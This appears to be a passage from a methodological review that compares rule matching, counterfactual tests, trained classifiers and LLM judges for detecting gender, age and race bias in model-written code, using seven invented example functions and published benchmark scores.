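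## The same code under four methods

The four methods can disagree about the same code. The seven invented functions below show where, with four that score job candidates, one that scores loan applicants and two that train a prediction model on old loans:

```python
def comment_only(c):
    # Do not consider gender.
    score = 2 if c.experience >= 3 else 0
    return score

def gender_rule(c):
    score = 2 if c.experience >= 3 else 0
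    if c.gender == "male":
        score += 1
    return score

def over_65_rule(c):
    score = 2 if c.experience >= 3 else 0
    if c.age > 65:
        score -= 1
    return score

def race_dropped(loans):
    X = loans[["income", "savings", "race"]]
    X = X.drop(columns=["race"])
    return LogisticRegression().fit(X, loans["repaid"])

def postcode_rule(a):
    score = 2 if a.income >= 30000 else 0
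    if a.postcode in RISKY_POSTCODES:
        score -= 1
    return score

def fairness_penalty(loans):
    X = loans[["income", "savings"]]
    return fit_with_penalty(X, loans["repaid"], group=loans["race"])

def broken_rule(c)
    score = 2 if c.experience >= 3 else 0
    if c.gender == "male":
        score += 1
    return score
```

`fit_with_penalty` stands for any training routine that penalises a model for approving different races at different rates. `broken_rule` is `gender_rule` with a colon missing from its first line, so it won't run. The function names are labels for the reader, and the verdicts below are for the same code with neutral names.

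The table uses one version of each method: the matcher `get_score` from Du and colleagues, the counterfactual tests of Huang and colleagues, the BERT classifier of Liu and colleagues, and the attribute-listing judge of Bui and colleagues. The protected attributes are gender, age and race. An asterisk means that experiments on similar code support the verdict. The other verdicts follow from how the method works, but for the classifier and the judge they are only expectations based on the training labels or instructions.

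| Function | Rule matching | Counterfactual test | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `comment_only` | Unbiased | Unbiased | Probably unbiased | Unbiased |
| `gender_rule` | Biased* | Biased* | Probably biased | Biased* |
| `over_65_rule` | Biased, if a pattern covers "> 65" | Unbiased*, or biased* with older test ages | Unclear | Biased |
| `race_dropped` | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unclear | Unbiased |
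| `postcode_rule` | Unbiased | Unbiased | Probably unbiased | Unbiased |
| `fairness_penalty` | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unclear | Biased |
| `broken_rule` | Biased | No verdict* | Probably biased | Biased |

### Why the verdicts differ

The methods should agree on the harmless comment only because it is harmless. Basha and colleagues include bias in comments and names among their types of bias. If a comment said that men make better engineers but the code below it ignored gender, a judge given their instructions should flag the comment, while a counterfactual test would find no bias.

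Huang and colleagues' tests missed the rule about people over 65 until they added older ages. Rabbi and colleagues' framework, Solar, takes its test values from fixed age bands, the oldest of which is "over 60", so it would miss the rule too if a tester used a 62-year-old to represent that band. FairCoder sorts ages into young, middle and elder, so `get_score` needs a pattern that turns "> 65" into "elder". The classifier's label is hard to predict because the age terms that Liu and colleagues list from one model's output are all words, such as "old" and "younger". The judge's task is the easiest, since it only has to recognise that the condition uses age.

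Three methods should find no bias in the pipeline that drops race, but `get_score` does so by luck. Deleting the `drop` line would make race a feature. The judge should then list race, and a counterfactual test would probably find applicants whose outcome changes with their race. `get_score` would still find no bias, because neither version awards points. The classifier's training data included no pipelines.

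None of the methods is likely to flag the postcode rule, because they all look for protected attributes and postcode isn't one. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the rule is unbiased. A judge told to look for proxies might flag it, though Gemini did this poorly when Basha and colleagues tried it. Determining whether the rule is biased would require data on who lives in the listed postcodes and whether they repay their loans.

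`fairness_penalty` resembles the earlier pipeline that reweighted small groups. It passes a counterfactual test, but the judge would probably list race as an influence. Bui and colleagues found no such pipeline in the sample they read, so no experiment has measured how often this mistake happens.

The function with the missing colon can't run, so counterfactual execution can't test it, but the other three methods need only its text. Huang and colleagues gave such functions to human readers, who made only 33 of the 1,961 findings of bias across five models and six attributes. But Huang and colleagues also left StarCoder and Code Llama out of their published results, because these models wrote so much faulty code that confirming bias would have taken extensive manual work. Bui and colleagues argue that a protected attribute in faulty code is still a problem. That is reasonable, since a programmer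 who adds the missing colon will probably leave the gender rule in place.

### One name for several quantities

If one language model had written all seven functions, its CBS would depend heavily on the method. The table assumes that no test age is above 65 and that the matcher can read the age rule. It leaves out the classifier because three of its verdicts are unclear.

| How the score is calculated | Biased | CBS |
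|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual tests, leaving out code that doesn't run | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Counterfactual tests, with people judging code that doesn't run | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Rule matching | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| LLM judge, counting functions that use any protected attribute | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| LLM judge, averaging over the three attributes | 4 of 21 | 19% |

The last two rows use the same verdicts. The judge lists gender in two functions, age in one and race in one, so four of the seven functions (57%) use a protected attribute. But the scores for each attribute are 29%, 14% and 14%, which average 19%.

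Published scores differ in the same ways:

| Study | A snippet counts as biased if | Divided by | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The classifier gives a probability of bias of at least 0.5 | All snippets | One per prompt |
| Huang and colleagues | Its output changes, or people judge that it would | All snippets | Separate scores, and one for any attribute |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Its output changes | Snippets that run | Separate scores, and one for any attribute |
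| Bui and colleagues | The judge lists the attribute | All snippets | Separate scores, then their average |

These differences can make unrelated figures look alike. Huang and colleagues report that 59.88% of GPT-4's functions were biased on at least one attribute. Bui and colleagues' abstract gives a similar figure for conditional code, 59.2%, but this is an average over attributes. Averaging GPT-4's six per-attribute scores from Huang and colleagues gives 23.5%. The two averages still aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4's is based on changed outputs, whereas Bui and colleagues count attributes that the code uses.

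Codex's 82.64% in the study by Liu and colleagues cannot be compared with the pipelines' 87.7% to judge which was less biased, because the two figures measure different things. The Codex figure is the share of completions that the classifier flagged, mostly for naming a group in functions such as `find_disgusting_people`. The pipeline figure is how often a prediction model received a given protected attribute as an input.

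Scores may not be comparable even when studies use the same definition. Huang et al. and Rabbi et al. both count changed outputs and tested GPT-3.5-turbo at temperature 1.0. The model's CBS for race was 1.80% in the first study and 19.42% in the second. For PaLM 2's code model, the figures were 0.90% and 10.44%. The versions of GPT-3.5-turbo may have differed, but the tasks and prompts, such as Solar's journalist example, probably matter more.

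Two studies of CodeLlama-7B on FairCoder report conflicting results, though both used the same matcher, `get_score`. Du and colleagues report an average refusal rate of 0.76, so the model used a given protected attribute in about 24% of its functions. Sun and colleagues report a bias rate of 0.78 without reasoning. The difference probably comes from something other than the matcher, perhaps the prompts or how each study combined the attributes.

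"Counterfactual" has more than one meaning too. Du and colleagues' measure, called counterfactual difference, changes the prompt rather than the input to a finished function. They tell a language model that a test person is male or female and ask it to invent the person's other attributes. They compare the share of favourable attributes that men and women receive, and treat a gap above 0.1 as obvious. This measures the language model's associations, so a large gap doesn't mean that the functions it writes will treat men and women differently.

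### Which comparisons are sound

Scores from one study are comparable if the prompts, the detection method and the denominator stay the same. Bui and colleagues' comparison between pipelines and conditional code meets this condition, as do the model rankings by Liu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, except where the scores are close. Rabbi and colleagues' results before and after repair are also comparable, because they cover the same 343 tasks.

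Bui and colleagues find more bias in pipelines than in conditional code, but the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. They give the average for pipelines as 87.7%, 88.3% and 83.3% in different places, so the gap is 28.5, 29.6 or 24.6 percentage points. The 83.3% is probably a typo that carried over into the subtraction. As printed, their table of temperature results shows more bias in conditional code than in pipelines, but its headings appear to be swapped, because the figures under "conditional statements" match the main results for pipelines.

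Even figures in the same table may not be comparable. Huang and colleagues report GPT-3.5-turbo's CBS at six temperatures. For gender, it stays between 9.59% and 13.37% up to a temperature of 0.8, then jumps to 22.75% at 1.0. But the published counts imply 344 functions at each of the lower temperatures and 334 at 1.0, and the figures at 1.0 are identical to those from the automated tests in the main experiment. The jump could therefore come from a different set of prompts, so the table is weak evidence about temperature.

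Comparisons between attributes also need care, because a counterfactual test with ten ages has more chances to expose a rule than one with two genders. Solar reduces this problem by giving every attribute four or five values.

### Studies that ran two methods on the same code

No published study appears to have run all four methods on the same snippets. Du and colleagues came closest, comparing `get_score` and GPT-4o with human labels on 200 functions. `get_score` was right on 192 and GPT-4o on 136, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Since the labels were yes or no, the two methods must have disagreed on between 56 and 72 functions, depending on how many of the matcher's eight errors GPT-4o shared.

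The set-up favoured the matcher, though. Du and colleagues had written `get_score` for this benchmark's format. GPT-4o had to begin its answer with the verdict, so it couldn't reason through the code first. It also had to check a list of attributes at once and exclude age in medical tasks. Bui and colleagues' judge has none of these constraints. The result shows that a matcher can beat a general-purpose model on code with a known format. On pipelines the order would almost certainly reverse, because they contain no points for `get_score` to find.

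Huang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-3.5-turbo was more limited, since it covered only functions that had already failed their tests. The model missed most of the bias, including every case involving occupation.

Rabbi and colleagues also ran Solar's tests on functions that an LLM reviewer had already checked. Of the 58 functions still biased after three rounds, 57 were biased by employment status. This comparison can't separate the reviewer's mistakes from the repairer's, since the reviewer may have reported bias in some of the 57 that the repairer then failed to fix.

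Sun and colleagues compared a keyword list with several trained detectors, but they applied both to the reasoning models write before their code. Their results may not hold for the code itself.

### What each method needs and what it establishes

| Method | Code must run | Data | Training | Hand labels | Calls to a large model | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matching | No | None | None | A sample, to check accuracy | None | A written rule gives groups different points |
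| Counterfactual test | Yes | Test values, plus a training dataset for pipelines | For pipelines only | A sample, to estimate missed cases | None | Changing the attribute alone changes the output for at least one input |
| Trained classifier | No | Example snippets | The classifier | Thousands | None | The snippet resembles code that people labelled biased |
| LLM judge | No | None | None | A sample, to estimate errors | At least one per snippet | The judge found that the decision uses the attribute |

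A positive result from a matcher, classifier or judge is only as reliable as the method's precision. A failed counterfactual test is stronger evidence because anyone can rerun the failing pair of inputs. For pipelines, though, the failure applies only to the model trained on that dataset with that random seed.

The best method depends on the task. A programmer who wants to check one function before using it should run counterfactual tests, which also help find the faulty rule. Keyword matching works well for a benchmark that fixes the form of the code, especially if researchers want to know which group gains and by how much. An LLM judge, with a hand-labelled sample to estimate its errors, is the most practical way to measure how often models include protected attributes in pipelines.

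The trained classifier is harder to find a use for. It would suit someone who needs to label a very large amount of similar code cheaply and already has thousands of reliable labels. For most new studies, an LLM judge avoids the need to label training data and can handle more kinds of code.

### Combining methods

An LLM judge can screen code, and counterfactual tests can then check the functions it flags. Suppose a model writes 1,000 conditional functions, of which 200 are biased, and the judge has a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 192 biased functions and 80 unbiased ones. If the tests detect 92% of the biased functions they run on and raise no false alarms, they confirm about 177, all of them biased. The judge misses eight of the other 23 biased functions, and the tests miss 15.

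Confirmation therefore improves precision but lowers recall. For conditional code, it makes more sense to start with the tests, which are practical to run on every function. They would find about 184 of the 200 biased functions in this example. The judge could then read the functions that passed the tests or failed to run, and would flag most of the remaining 16 along with about 80 unbiased ones. Somebody would have to check those flags by hand or write further tests.

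The judge's output can also help the tester choose better test values. If the judge flags a condition on ages over 65, the tester can add a 66-year-old and run the function again. Huang and colleagues' objection to tests written by a language model matters less here, because the judge supplies only an input and the test only checks whether two answers match. A useless value would waste a run but wouldn't cause a false alarm, as long as the program changes only one attribute and the code isn't random.

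For pipelines, it is better to screen with the judge first because every test requires training a model. The judge flags pipelines that appear to use race, and the tester trains only those, or a random sample of them if there are too many. The tests show how many applicants' outcomes change with race, which the judge can't determine from the code. The tester should also run the same tests on a sample of the pipelines the judge did not flag, or the judge's misses will go unnoticed.

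When the judge lists an attribute but the output never changes, the tests may lack the right value or the judge may be wrong. The rule may also never affect a decision, or the attribute may serve only to make training fairer, as in `fairness_penalty`. If the output changes but the judge did not list the attribute, the judge has probably missed something, unless the code uses randomness. Reading these disagreements is a better use of an expert's time than reading snippets on which both methods agree, though a small sample of the agreements is still worth checking for proxies.

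Some methods can be combined without any tests. In Rabbi and colleagues' system, searching the finished functions for attribute names would catch any restricted attribute that the reviewer had let through. This would take very little effort, though a person would still need to check the lists.

Bui and colleagues suggest having a language model check the code for protected attributes before deployment and warn the user, who could then ask for a new version that leaves out specific attributes. They tested detection and regeneration separately and got good results from both, except that the smallest model often ignored the instruction to leave attributes out. They did not test the whole procedure with real users, who might disregard the warning or name only some of the attributes.
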